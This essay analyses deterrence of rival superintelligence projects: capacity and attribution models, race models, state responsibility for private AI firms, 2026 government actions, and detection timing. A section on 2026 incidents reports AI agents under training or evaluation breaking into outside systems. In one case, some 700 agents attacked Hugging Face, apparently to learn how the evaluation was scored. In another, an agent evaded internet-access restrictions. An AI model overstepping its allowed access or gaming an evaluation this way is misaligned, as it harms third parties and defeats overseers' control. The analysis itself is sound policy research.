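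If the deterrer can make R attacks, and a developer gains G by crossing the line but loses L if attacked, crossing is worthwhile once the number of violators exceeds RL/G, which is 7.5 here. Universal violation among eight developers is therefore fragile, because if one stops, the other seven do better to stop too. Among twelve, five would have to stop before the rest had a reason to follow. To rule out universal violation among n developers, the deterrer must be able to make more than nG/L attacks, which means four for eight developers, five for twelve and 41 for a hundred.

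Greater capacity can also lead to less punishment. A deterrer that can carry out three attacks will use all three if every developer violates, but if it can carry out four, no developer has a reason to violate and it attacks nobody. Kleiman and Kilmer also find that a temporary increase in capacity can have a lasting effect if it lasts long enough to tip the group into compliance.

Their other remedy needs no extra capacity. The deterrer announces an order of priority and concentrates on one target at a time. The first developer on the list knows that the deterrer will attack it if it crosses the line, so it complies. The second developer then knows that the deterrer has no one above it to attack, so it complies too, and so on down the list. In principle, the capacity for one attack can restrain all eight developers. Kleiman calls a gradual version of this "dynamic concentration", in which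 the enforcer brings a small group under control and then uses the freed capacity to cover more people. He cites American probation and drug enforcement programmes as evidence that it can work.

The order of punishment can also depend on who acts first. *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* (2024) considers a lobby that wants to stop policymakers from supporting a policy. The lobby threatens to punish supporters in the order they speak up. Since nobody wants to go first, it can silence all of them with a budget large enough to punish one. A later version, *Reaction time* (2025), contrasts this with demonstrations and riots, where people act simultaneously and the size of the budget becomes crucial again. Threatening whoever crosses the line first would be well suited to deterring AI developers that advance at different speeds and can see each other's progress. It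 would be much less useful if the same breakthrough let several of them cross in the same month.

For AI, the weak point in both remedies is that they rely on the first punishment being certain. If a maiming attack succeeds no more than 40% of the time, the developer at the top of the list expects to lose at most 4, which is no more than it would gain, so it has no reason to comply and the chain never starts. The gain may also depend on what the others do. A firm that crosses alone could hope for sole control of superintelligence, which it might value at far more than 10, and then even certain punishment would not deter it. Publishing the list would also be provocative, since it would name the American or Chinese company that a foreign government intended to attack first.

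Developers might also cross the line by accident, for example because a model turns out to be better at AI research than they expected. *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003) shows that when a regulator has a limited budget, mistakes by firms can tip an industry from high compliance to low. Warnings make this much less likely if the regulator drops the case once the violation ends. A government using MAIM would have to give such a warning openly or through private channels. Covert sabotage would be a poor substitute because the developer might mistake it for a technical fault.

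### Hiding among other suspects

A priority list is useless if the deterrer can't tell who crossed the line. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem for cyberattacks. One of several potential attackers may get an opportunity to strike, and the defender then receives an imperfect signal, so it may miss a real attack, perceive one that never happened or blame the wrong party. Retaliating gives the defender a payoff of y if the suspect is guilty and y − 1, a loss, if the suspect is innocent. The defender therefore retaliates only if it believes the probability of guilt is greater than 1 − y. If y = ¼, it must be more than 75% sure.

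One aggressive actor emboldens the others by drawing suspicion away from them. Suppose investigators find a trace of forbidden AI research in a cloud company's records. Developer B would leave such a trace 60% of the time and developer A 20% of the time. If the two are equally likely to have broken the rule, the trace makes B 75% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for retaliation. If A then becomes three times as likely to break the rule, the same trace makes B only 50% likely to be guilty, and B no longer has to fear retaliation. B is then freer to break the rule, which in turn makes A less suspect.

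Baliga and colleagues prove that, in their general model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less often and some may attack more. American officials believe that Russian military intelligence took advantage of suspicion of North Korea when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses.

Adding suspects weakens the evidence against any one of them, even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose all developers are equally likely to have broken the rule, and that doing so would leave the trace 60% of the time for B and 20% of the time for any other developer. Finding the trace then makes B's guilt 50% likely among four developers and 21% likely among twelve. For the deterrer to be 75% sure that B is guilty, B would have to be three times as likely as any other developer to leave the trace if there are two suspects, and 33 times as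 likely if there are twelve.

Unlike the model with scarce punishment, this one has a single stable outcome. Suspicion depends on how often the attackers strike relative to each other, so if they all attack twice as often, each remains at least as suspect as before. This result assumes that the defender can retaliate against everyone it believes guilty. A deterrer that had doubtful evidence and could carry out only a few attacks would face both problems at once.

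Better detection can backfire. In one example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. Iran initially misses a third of each country's attacks. The other two-thirds of Israeli attacks produce signal 1. A third of Saudi attacks also produce signal 1, and another third produce signal 2, which Israeli attacks never produce. Fear of retaliation limits Israel to attacking on 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia to attacking on 50%. At these rates, an attack that produces signal 1 is 76% likely to be Israeli, and one that produces signal 2 is certain to be Saudi, so Iran retaliates after either signal.

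Iran then improves its detection and catches every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now produce signal 2. At the old attack rates, there is only a 38% chance that Saudi Arabia is behind signal 2, so Iran stops retaliating after it. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Because some Saudi attacks produce signal 1, the chance that Israel is behind signal 1 falls to 62%. Iran stops retaliating after that signal too, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity, so Iran no longer deters either country even though it detects more attacks than before.

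Even a single attacker can benefit when the defender gets better information. In another example, the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in just a quarter of North Korean attacks. A suspected attack without the code now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States retaliates less often in those cases. North Korea raises its attack rate from 25% to 33% of its opportunities.

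In the model, reducing false alarms always helps, and so does detecting more attacks whose perpetrators the defender can identify correctly. A monitoring system that detects secret AI training runs but misidentifies their owners could be worse than one that misses some of the runs.

Baliga and colleagues also warn against focusing only on the most dangerous adversaries, as the 2018 US defence strategy did with China and Russia. If the defender blamed every attack on those two, anyone else could attack without being punished. Baliga and colleagues recommend directing extra retaliation at the attackers most likely to be deterred by it, for instance because their attacks are easy to trace. For AI, this might mean making the firmest threats against a mid-sized developer with one well-known data centre, even if a better-hidden rival is more ambitious.

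It is doubtful how far the model applies to AI today, because a government that discovered an intelligence recursion in a huge data centre could usually tell which company was responsible from the site's location and owner. Attribution would be harder if several developers rented capacity at the same site, or if someone was running stolen weights.

The model may be more relevant to sabotage, with governments as the attackers and the developer's host state as the defender. During the Stuxnet attack, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers and domestic saboteurs for the damage to their centrifuges. If several governments are likely to be tampering with AI projects, each can expect less retaliation because suspicion can fall on the most aggressive of them. This makes their threats more credible, but it also makes them more likely to sabotage projects that have broken no rule.

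### More governments able to attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect its project to be disabled "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". Every rival able to disable the project therefore has a veto over it, and a developer that reassures the United States may still have to worry about China or Russia.

More rivals make the threat stronger, because any one of them can veto a project by attacking it. If each of five rivals independently has a 50% chance of attacking a project that crosses the line, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will. But more rivals also make a mistaken attack more likely. If each has a 10% chance of attacking a project that is within the rules, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will.

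| Rivals | Chance of attack if the project crosses the line | Chance of attack if it complies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| 3 | 87.5% | 27% | 60 points |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 56 points |
| 12 | over 99% | 72% | 28 points |

A developer has a reason to comply only if compliance makes an attack less likely, so whether deterrence works depends on the difference between the two chances. In this example, the difference is largest with three rivals. With more rivals, the chance of an attack on a violator can hardly rise, while the chance of a mistaken attack keeps growing. If a developer gains 4 by crossing the line and loses 10 if attacked, as before, the difference must be more than 40 percentage points for deterrence to work, and it falls below that with nine rivals.

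This is the unilateralist's curse again, with governments in place of developers. Each rival judges the project separately, and the most alarmed one decides for all of them. If two of the five rivals had to agree before an attack, the chance of a mistaken attack would fall from 41% to 8%, while the chance of attacking a real violator would still be 81%. Governments acting alone and in secret have no obvious way to follow such a rule.

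The rivals' errors may also be correlated. If all five relied on the same satellite images or shared intelligence, they would tend to misjudge the same projects, and the chance of a mistaken attack would stay closer to 10%. The extra rivals would also add less to the threat, since they would overlook the same violations.

To reduce such errors, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually inspect projects on site and report only whether each one is keeping to its declared limits. Governments could also share control of off-switches. Controls on advanced chips would stop a reckless regime from building a large AI project, but the regime might still be able to sabotage somebody else's by bribing an employee or damaging a cooling system, neither of which requires a frontier data centre.

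So far the rivals have acted independently. In reality each knows that others may act, and it may prefer to let them take the risk. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Everyone benefits if one member of a group acts, but whoever acts bears the cost alone. Let b be the harm that each rival avoids if someone stops the project and c the cost to a rival that attacks it. If c is smaller than b, a single rival always attacks. Among n identical rivals that choose independently, the chance that nobody attacks is

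(c / b)^(n / (n − 1))

With b = 10 and c = 4, the chance that somebody attacks is 84% with two rivals, 68% with five and 63% with twelve. Adding rivals makes each one so much less willing to attack that the overall threat weakens. Real states differ, so the one with the most to lose or the best hackers might attack while the others did not. A developer would then need to worry mainly about that state.

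How serious this problem is depends on how much an attacker loses by acting (c). With five rivals, somebody attacks 94% of the time if c = 1, but only 24% of the time if c = 8. An attacker loses relatively little by covert tampering, especially when several other governments are under suspicion, but could lose an enormous amount by launching a missile strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. More rivals would therefore tend to produce too much interference at the bottom of MAIM's escalation ladder and too little willingness to act at the top.

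### What models of the AI race leave out

Recent formal models of the AI race mostly have only two players. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would choose to pause the development of superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, a state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Whether the states would pause depends mainly on C, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely.

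The paper's formulas give two thresholds for C, which is how bad a state considers a catastrophe relative to how good it considers a safe victory. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with fairly low uncertainty about the technology, both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to do whatever the other does, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. A state with a C of 5, for example, would pause only if it trusted its rival to do the same.

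Roussel and colleagues think a two-player model is enough for now because computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated. They leave a model with more players to future work. They expect additional players to narrow the conditions under which a pause is rational, based on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's findings.

A rough extension of their formulas to n equally capable states supports this, assuming that racing multiplies a state's odds of winning by the same factor as in the two-player model. The threshold for joining a pause that all the others observe rises from 1.6 with two states to 3.1 with five and 3.7 with twelve. The threshold for pausing while everyone else races rises from 8.9 with two states to 14.8 with five and 17.1 with twelve. Twelve states could still pause together, but they would need to fear a catastrophe more than twice as much as two states would.

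David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also models two players but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Tan assumes that the race has already begun. A catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so when a player compares deploying its system with waiting, the harm counts the same on both sides and cancels out. The potential disaster gives neither player a reason to slow down, however large it is.

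Tan contrasts this with a two-player RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The players in that model decide whether to cooperate before the race starts. The disagreement therefore suggests that a deterrer should make its threat before either side believes the race is under way.

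In Tan's model, each of two players loses D in a catastrophe, for a total loss of 2D, so a player that considers only its own loss ignores half the harm. If the same accounting applied to twelve players, each would ignore eleven-twelfths of it. Tan does not extend the model this way, and adding players might also reduce the winner's prize or slow the race. None of these race models includes a government that can sabotage the others, so we cannot tell from them whether threats of sabotage would offset the effect of having more players.

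Roussel and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which adding more states would not remove. Like Delaney, they treat each nation as a single rational actor, although groups within it have their own incentives. A governing party, for example, wants to win the next election.

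## Can a state be held responsible for the private AI firms on its territory?

A threat against a private developer usually has to work through the host state, which must then restrain the firm. If Beijing warned the White House that an American company was about to start an intelligence recursion, US officials would have to find out whether the claim was true, decide to act and make the company stop. Models that treat each country as a single decision-maker leave out the government's need to restrain the firm.

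| The host state needs | What this means | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An accurate picture of what the firm is training and running, including unreleased models | The firm tells nobody, or does not know itself |
| Legal power | Authority to stop training and internal use as well as sales | The law covers only exports or public release, or a court blocks the order |
| Will | A preference for restraint over the advantage that the project promises | Officials fear losing the race or think the rival is bluffing |
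| Speed | Time to find out, decide and act before the dangerous capability exists | Disclosure is slow, or the breakout time is very short |

This route works only if all four conditions hold. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the route would work only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). For it to work 90% of the time, each would have to hold about 97% of the time. In practice the conditions affect each other. A government that badly wants to restrain its firms can pass laws and send in inspectors, so a lack of will is a bigger problem than a gap in the law.

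### What the law requires of states

A state can be responsible in law because a firm's conduct counts as its own, or because it failed to prevent harm that it should have prevented. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out when conduct counts as a state's own in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. In general, a state does not answer for what private parties do. The main exceptions are these:

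- Under Article 5, a state answers for a company that exercises governmental authority under its law, such as a contractor that guards prisoners.
- Under Article 8, it answers for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.
- Under Article 11, it answers for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own.

A state does not control a private group merely by supporting it. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but did not attribute their abuses to the United States because it had not controlled the particular operations. By this standard, subsidies, defence contracts and safety reviews would not make a company's training of a model attributable to the United States, but an order to train it would.

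A state can also become responsible for private conduct by endorsing it afterward. Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, and the Court held that the occupation became an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed it. A president who responded to a Chinese protest about a private AI project by claiming it as a national one would bring the state closer to being responsible for it.

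Conduct attributed to a state is unlawful only if it also breaches an obligation, and no treaty forbids a company to train a powerful model. A rival would therefore struggle to defend a maiming attack as a countermeasure, because the Commission's rules allow countermeasures only against a state that has broken the law, and never by force. The rival might plead necessity instead, but it would have to show a grave and imminent peril and no other way of averting it. MAIM is a claim about what states will do, so these gaps do not refute it, but they leave a rival with no agreed legal complaint to bring to the host state before making threats.

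The duty to prevent harm, known as due diligence, is easier to apply to private firms. The *Corfu Channel* case (1949) arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice did not establish who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. A state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. The duty is to make reasonable efforts, so a state that makes them has not broken it, even if it fails to prevent the harm.

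Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands have said that it does, while the United States and the United Kingdom said in 2021 that they did not see enough state practice to establish such a rule. The duty also depends heavily on what a government knows. A government that never inspects the AI laboratories on its territory is harder to fault than one that inspects them and is slow to act. This gives governments a reason not to inspect, which is a problem for a regime that relies on host states to know what their firms are doing.

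Space law is stricter. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (1967), states bear international responsibility for national activities in space even when a private company carries them out, and they must authorise and continually supervise those companies. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to let companies in. Lawyers disagree about whether it makes every private act in space an act of the state, but at a minimum, a government cannot excuse itself by claiming not to know what its company was launching.

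Such a rule for AI would make the United States responsible for a frontier developer from the moment the developer began a project, and would require the government to license and monitor the work. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, proposes something similar but narrower in the online magazine Persuasion. Under his proposed agreement, each member state would ensure that nobody developed superintelligence on its territory. Members would use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence against outsiders who tried.

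### The order of June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 how fast it can act against a developer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Amazon told senior White House officials on 12 June about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government responded at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), with an order barring every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic.

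Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but they had never used one this broadly.

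The episode is good evidence that a state has the legal power to act against an AI company and can use it quickly. One letter took a product away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, without a new statute or a court hearing. But export law controls who receives a technology, while a deterrence regime would need to control whether a company develops it. According to Anthropic, the order left American staff free to use the models and train their successors.

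Such an order could still slow development indirectly. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at the leading American laboratories. Barring them from their laboratories' best models for long would disrupt research there, though the order would be a poor tool for slowing development.

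The government's knowledge looks weaker than its power. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. It also reported that CAISI's researchers considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in giving this account, and the government has not publicly given its own. If the company is right, the government acted decisively on a misunderstanding. A rival who only wanted a project stopped would welcome that, but officials who cannot judge a technical report are as likely to miss a real danger as to overreact to a small one.

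The settlement gave officials more information. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose them. Anthropic also promised to give designated officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to have its technical staff work alongside the government's testers.

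OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that both companies disliked this case-by-case treatment and wanted the administration to set out a regular process in writing. An executive order of 2 June had already created a voluntary process, in which developers can offer a model to the government for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. These arrangements all centre on release, but an intelligence recursion would take place inside the laboratory, on models the company might not plan to release for months, if ever.

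Beijing could reasonably read the June order as an attempt to protect an American lead, because it kept a powerful cyber tool away from foreigners while letting Americans continue building the next one. The motive was unclear even to American observers. The Stimson Center notes that the government's new controls followed a public clash with Anthropic over military use of its models, and that governments can use safety measures to discipline a company they dislike. A rival could learn little from this case about when Washington would restrain a firm, because political motives were so hard to separate from concerns about danger.

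### The September accord and the firms' own pauses

Washington's next major step left control with the companies. On 29 September, President Trump and six firms signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

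The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December 2026 each firm is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will keep its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the firms are to have minimum internal standards and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. These steps would create records that a government could later demand, but none gives officials the power to halt a training run.

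OpenAI and Anthropic halted some work themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in deployment-focused training, which the company announced on 18 August, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which it lifted on 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Press Trust of India reported a broader pause at OpenAI after an agent evaded restrictions on internet access during training on 20 September. The reported pause covered other training, evaluation and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models.

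These pauses make one part of the indirect route look easier. A company can stop large projects at short notice and survive commercially, so it could comply with an order to stop. But each company chose what to pause and when to resume. OpenAI released a stronger flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. A foreign government would have had to take the companies' word that they had stopped and would have had no say in the conditions for restarting.

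### What Beijing can require

China's government has wider formal powers over its developers. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law (2017) requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the Communist Party has committees inside many private companies. Under the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services (2023), a developer must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with regulators before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Companies take such rules seriously. In July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their humanlike custom agents as new rules approached.

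The Interim Measures do not apply to research that a company keeps from the public, so they give regulators no routine view of unreleased models. The American system has the same gap. Chinese officials could still demand the information under other laws or summon the company's managers, but they would first have to suspect something.

Beijing would thus face fewer legal obstacles to complying with an American threat than Washington would to complying with a Chinese one. But Chinese compliance might be harder to confirm. American firms announce pauses and dispute government orders in public, so foreign analysts can learn a good deal from what they say. If Beijing quietly told a laboratory to stop, Washington might not be able to tell whether the laboratory had obeyed or was continuing in secret.

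### When a firm's agents break into someone else's systems

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task on its own using software tools. In 2026, agents that American firms were training or testing broke into outside organisations several times. Nobody has published evidence that a government ordered any of these intrusions, but they show how long it takes to identify who is behind an intrusion, even when the firm responsible eventually comes forward.

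| Organisation affected | Act | Developer's discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations reached by Anthropic's models | from April | by 30 July | 30 July |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal, reached by an OpenAI agent | 19 June | by 12 August | private email on 10 September, public announcement later that month |
| Hugging Face, attacked by OpenAI agents | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI's full report on 26 August |

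Hugging Face, which hosts a library of open models, disclosed the attack on it four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a cyber evaluation had taken part in the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. An outsider would have been more likely to suspect an intelligence service of an attack of that size.

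Anthropic disclosed its cases together, the Anadolu Agency reported, saying that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during wrongly configured evaluations. The earliest breach dated back to April, so more than three months could have passed before the company announced it.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in Information Age, reconstructs the fullest timeline, which comes from documents the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation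 runs.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the act on either country's calendar. It had recorded the breach 54 days after the act, then took another 29 days to send the email. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives 84 days because it counts from the American date of the act to the Australian date of the email.

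Further delay followed in Canberra. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, 92 days after it happened. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and officials rated the impact as low. If a project could get from recursion to superintelligence in three months, as in a fast scenario, a warning that took this long would arrive too late.

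Some of the silence was deliberate. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaving models, with six cases that did not appear to include the Australian one. The framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a slower track for security reasons. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to comment publicly unless both sides agreed. Both had sensible reasons, since publicity can help other attackers, but to a third country their silence would look the same as a cover-up.

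Suppose the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry. Its investigators might have traced the intrusion to an American company's systems and considered three explanations: an intelligence operation under commercial cover, spying by the company, or a runaway agent. In June 2026, a runaway agent would have sounded like an excuse. If Beijing had asked Washington for an explanation, and Washington had asked OpenAI before August, the company might have honestly denied involvement and later had to withdraw the denial, which would have made the next honest denial harder to believe.

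Some evidence could have pointed away from the US government. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government sites over the summer, which an operation run by the US government would have little reason to do. But China would have learned this only after the event. Now that such accidents are publicly known, a government that uses a company's agents to spy can also blame a runaway model, and will sound more plausible than it would have a year earlier. Each genuine accident gives cover to others, as an aggressive rival does in Baliga and colleagues' model of attribution.

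On the public facts, the United States would not be legally responsible for the Medicare breach. Those facts do not show that it instructed or controlled the agent, so Article 8 does not apply, and a due diligence claim would need proof that American officials knew or should have known. Australia turned to its own law instead, setting up a taskforce, seeking advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, and planning AI safety legislation for 2027. Under a rule like Article VI, the United States would have been responsible from 19 June and would have had a strong reason to make OpenAI report sooner.

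The United States and China have begun to set up a way to exchange such reports. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, note that the two presidents ended their September summit without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that talks were to follow by November. That month, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents and planned to hold exchanges on how to test models before release. Such a line could shorten the diplomatic part of the delay, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded its own agent's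 intrusion.

### Will governments take control?

Many who expect deterrence to work assume governments will step in once the stakes are clear. In the 2025 interview, Hendrycks said he did not expect companies to stop voluntarily, but he thought states would act to prevent an intelligence explosion as more decision-makers came to believe in it. Delaney likewise expects Chinese attacks to draw in the US government, but MIRI's essay warns that a government afraid of losing may let its firms keep going.

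Events in the first half of 2026 fit the expectation of control quite well. According to the Stimson Center, the US administration was firmly hands-off until the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model became clear in April. By June it was vetting models and had forced one off the market. On the day the administration lifted the controls, the CIA director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

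The events of the autumn fit MIRI's view better. The September accord was voluntary. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quotes him saying "we have to watch it". He called his country the world leader in the technology and wanted it to stay free of international rules. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed at the same summit that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this.

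These records are compatible if controlling access to a model is treated separately from restraining development. Washington moved within hours when it thought foreigners could misuse an American model, but it did not order a company to stop training a more powerful one in any of these episodes. Limiting access costs a company revenue but leaves the national lead intact. MIRI expects a frightened government to refuse to stop development because doing so would give up some of that lead. The 2026 evidence therefore favours MIRI on whether a government would restrain development, which is the point that matters most for deterrence.

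The events of 2026 do not settle the matter, because no rival has publicly tested Washington with a specific threat against a specific project. If a rival made a credible threat, Washington would have to weigh the risk of attack against the chance of winning when deciding whether to let the firm continue. Hendrycks and Delaney could fairly argue that 2026 shows how a government behaves before deterrence begins.

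Even a government that takes control of an AI project may not restrain it. If Washington nationalised a frontier project, it would have complete knowledge of the project and legal power over it, Beijing would know whom to threaten, and the project's conduct would legally count as the state's own. But the government could also give the project more money, more chips and military protection, and a company that had chosen to be cautious might then have to race. The June settlement may create a milder version of this problem. As officials test models and work beside a company's staff, they become better able to stop a dangerous project, but a suspicious rival finds it harder to believe that the company acts independently.

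### Data centres in other countries

When a developer trains its model abroad, two states have authority over the project. If an American company uses one of the American-owned data centres in the UAE, for example, the United States has authority over the company as its home state, while the UAE has authority over the building, the electricity and the people on site. The United States could stop the project by giving the company an order, and the UAE could stop it by cutting the power. A rival that wants the project stopped can therefore approach either government and needs only one to agree.

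Each government can also leave the job to the other. The UAE would know how much power the site draws but probably not what its chips are computing, since the developer can run the work from California. Washington could learn that from the company but might have no inspectors at the site. Under the *Corfu Channel* rule, the duty to prevent harm falls first on the country whose territory is in use, and here that is the UAE, which is likely to know less than the United States. A rival might still prefer to threaten the UAE, because a small state is less able to retaliate than the United States. An attack on the building would violate Emirati sovereignty and destroy American property, so both governments might feel bound to respond.

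Under the June order, Anthropic's users lost access wherever they lived, which shows how far a home state's power can reach. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to build its own AI. The Stimson Center expects that other countries may turn to Chinese models for the same reason. Each such order therefore gives other states a reason to stop relying on the home state's firms, and if they succeed, a future regime will have to include more home states.

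Space law deals with divided authority by making several states liable for the same launch. Under the Liability Convention (1972), a victim can claim full compensation from the state that launches an object, the state that arranges the launch or the state whose territory or facility is used. A similar rule for AI would prevent the United States and the UAE from each avoiding liability by blaming the other, but it would not guarantee that either acted in time. In 2017, for example, American regulators refused to approve four satellites from the start-up Swarm Technologies because they thought the satellites were too small to track reliably. Swarm launched them from India in January 2018, and the regulators fined it $900,000 that December, when the satellites had been in orbit for most of a year.

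A strict rule might also encourage firms to move. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries with light supervision, and AI developers could try the same with their headquarters. The leading developers would find this difficult today because they depend on American investors, chips and cloud companies. A smaller developer that needed only a few thousand chips would have many more countries to choose from.

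## Can rivals detect a project whose computing is spread over many sites?

Before a rival can attack a project, or press the host state to stop it, somebody has to notice that the developer has crossed the red line. Deterrence then depends on a simple timing condition:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Detection time runs from the moment a developer crosses a red line until a rival knows about it. Response time covers the decision to act and the act itself, whether that is a demand to the host government or a maiming attack. In its essay, MIRI doubts that any government could detect and respond in time if the red line were set at intelligence recursion.

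Detection takes longer when there are more developers to review. Suppose one team of analysts needs two weeks to tell whether a developer has crossed the line, and then moves on to the next. The team would finish a review of each developer every four weeks if there were two developers, and every 24 weeks if there were twelve. Assume also that a review catches any breach that happens by the day the review ends, that breaches happen at random moments, and that a response takes eight weeks. The table gives the chance that the rival acts in time.

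| Developers | Longest detection time | Breakout in 13 weeks | Breakout in 26 weeks | Breakout in 104 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 weeks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 10 weeks | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 24 weeks | 21% | 75% | 100% |
| 40 | 80 weeks | 6% | 23% | 100% |

More analysts would help. Five teams could review all twelve developers every 4.8 weeks, which is fast enough even for the 13-week breakout. But if developers spread their work over more sites and each review took four weeks instead of two, the rival would need ten teams to keep that pace.

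A slow breakout is easier for rivals to detect, but Delaney points out that the United States may never gain a decisive advantage if progress towards superintelligence is too slow. Progress that is too fast may take China by surprise, though he thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give it time to notice and respond.

### The observability problem

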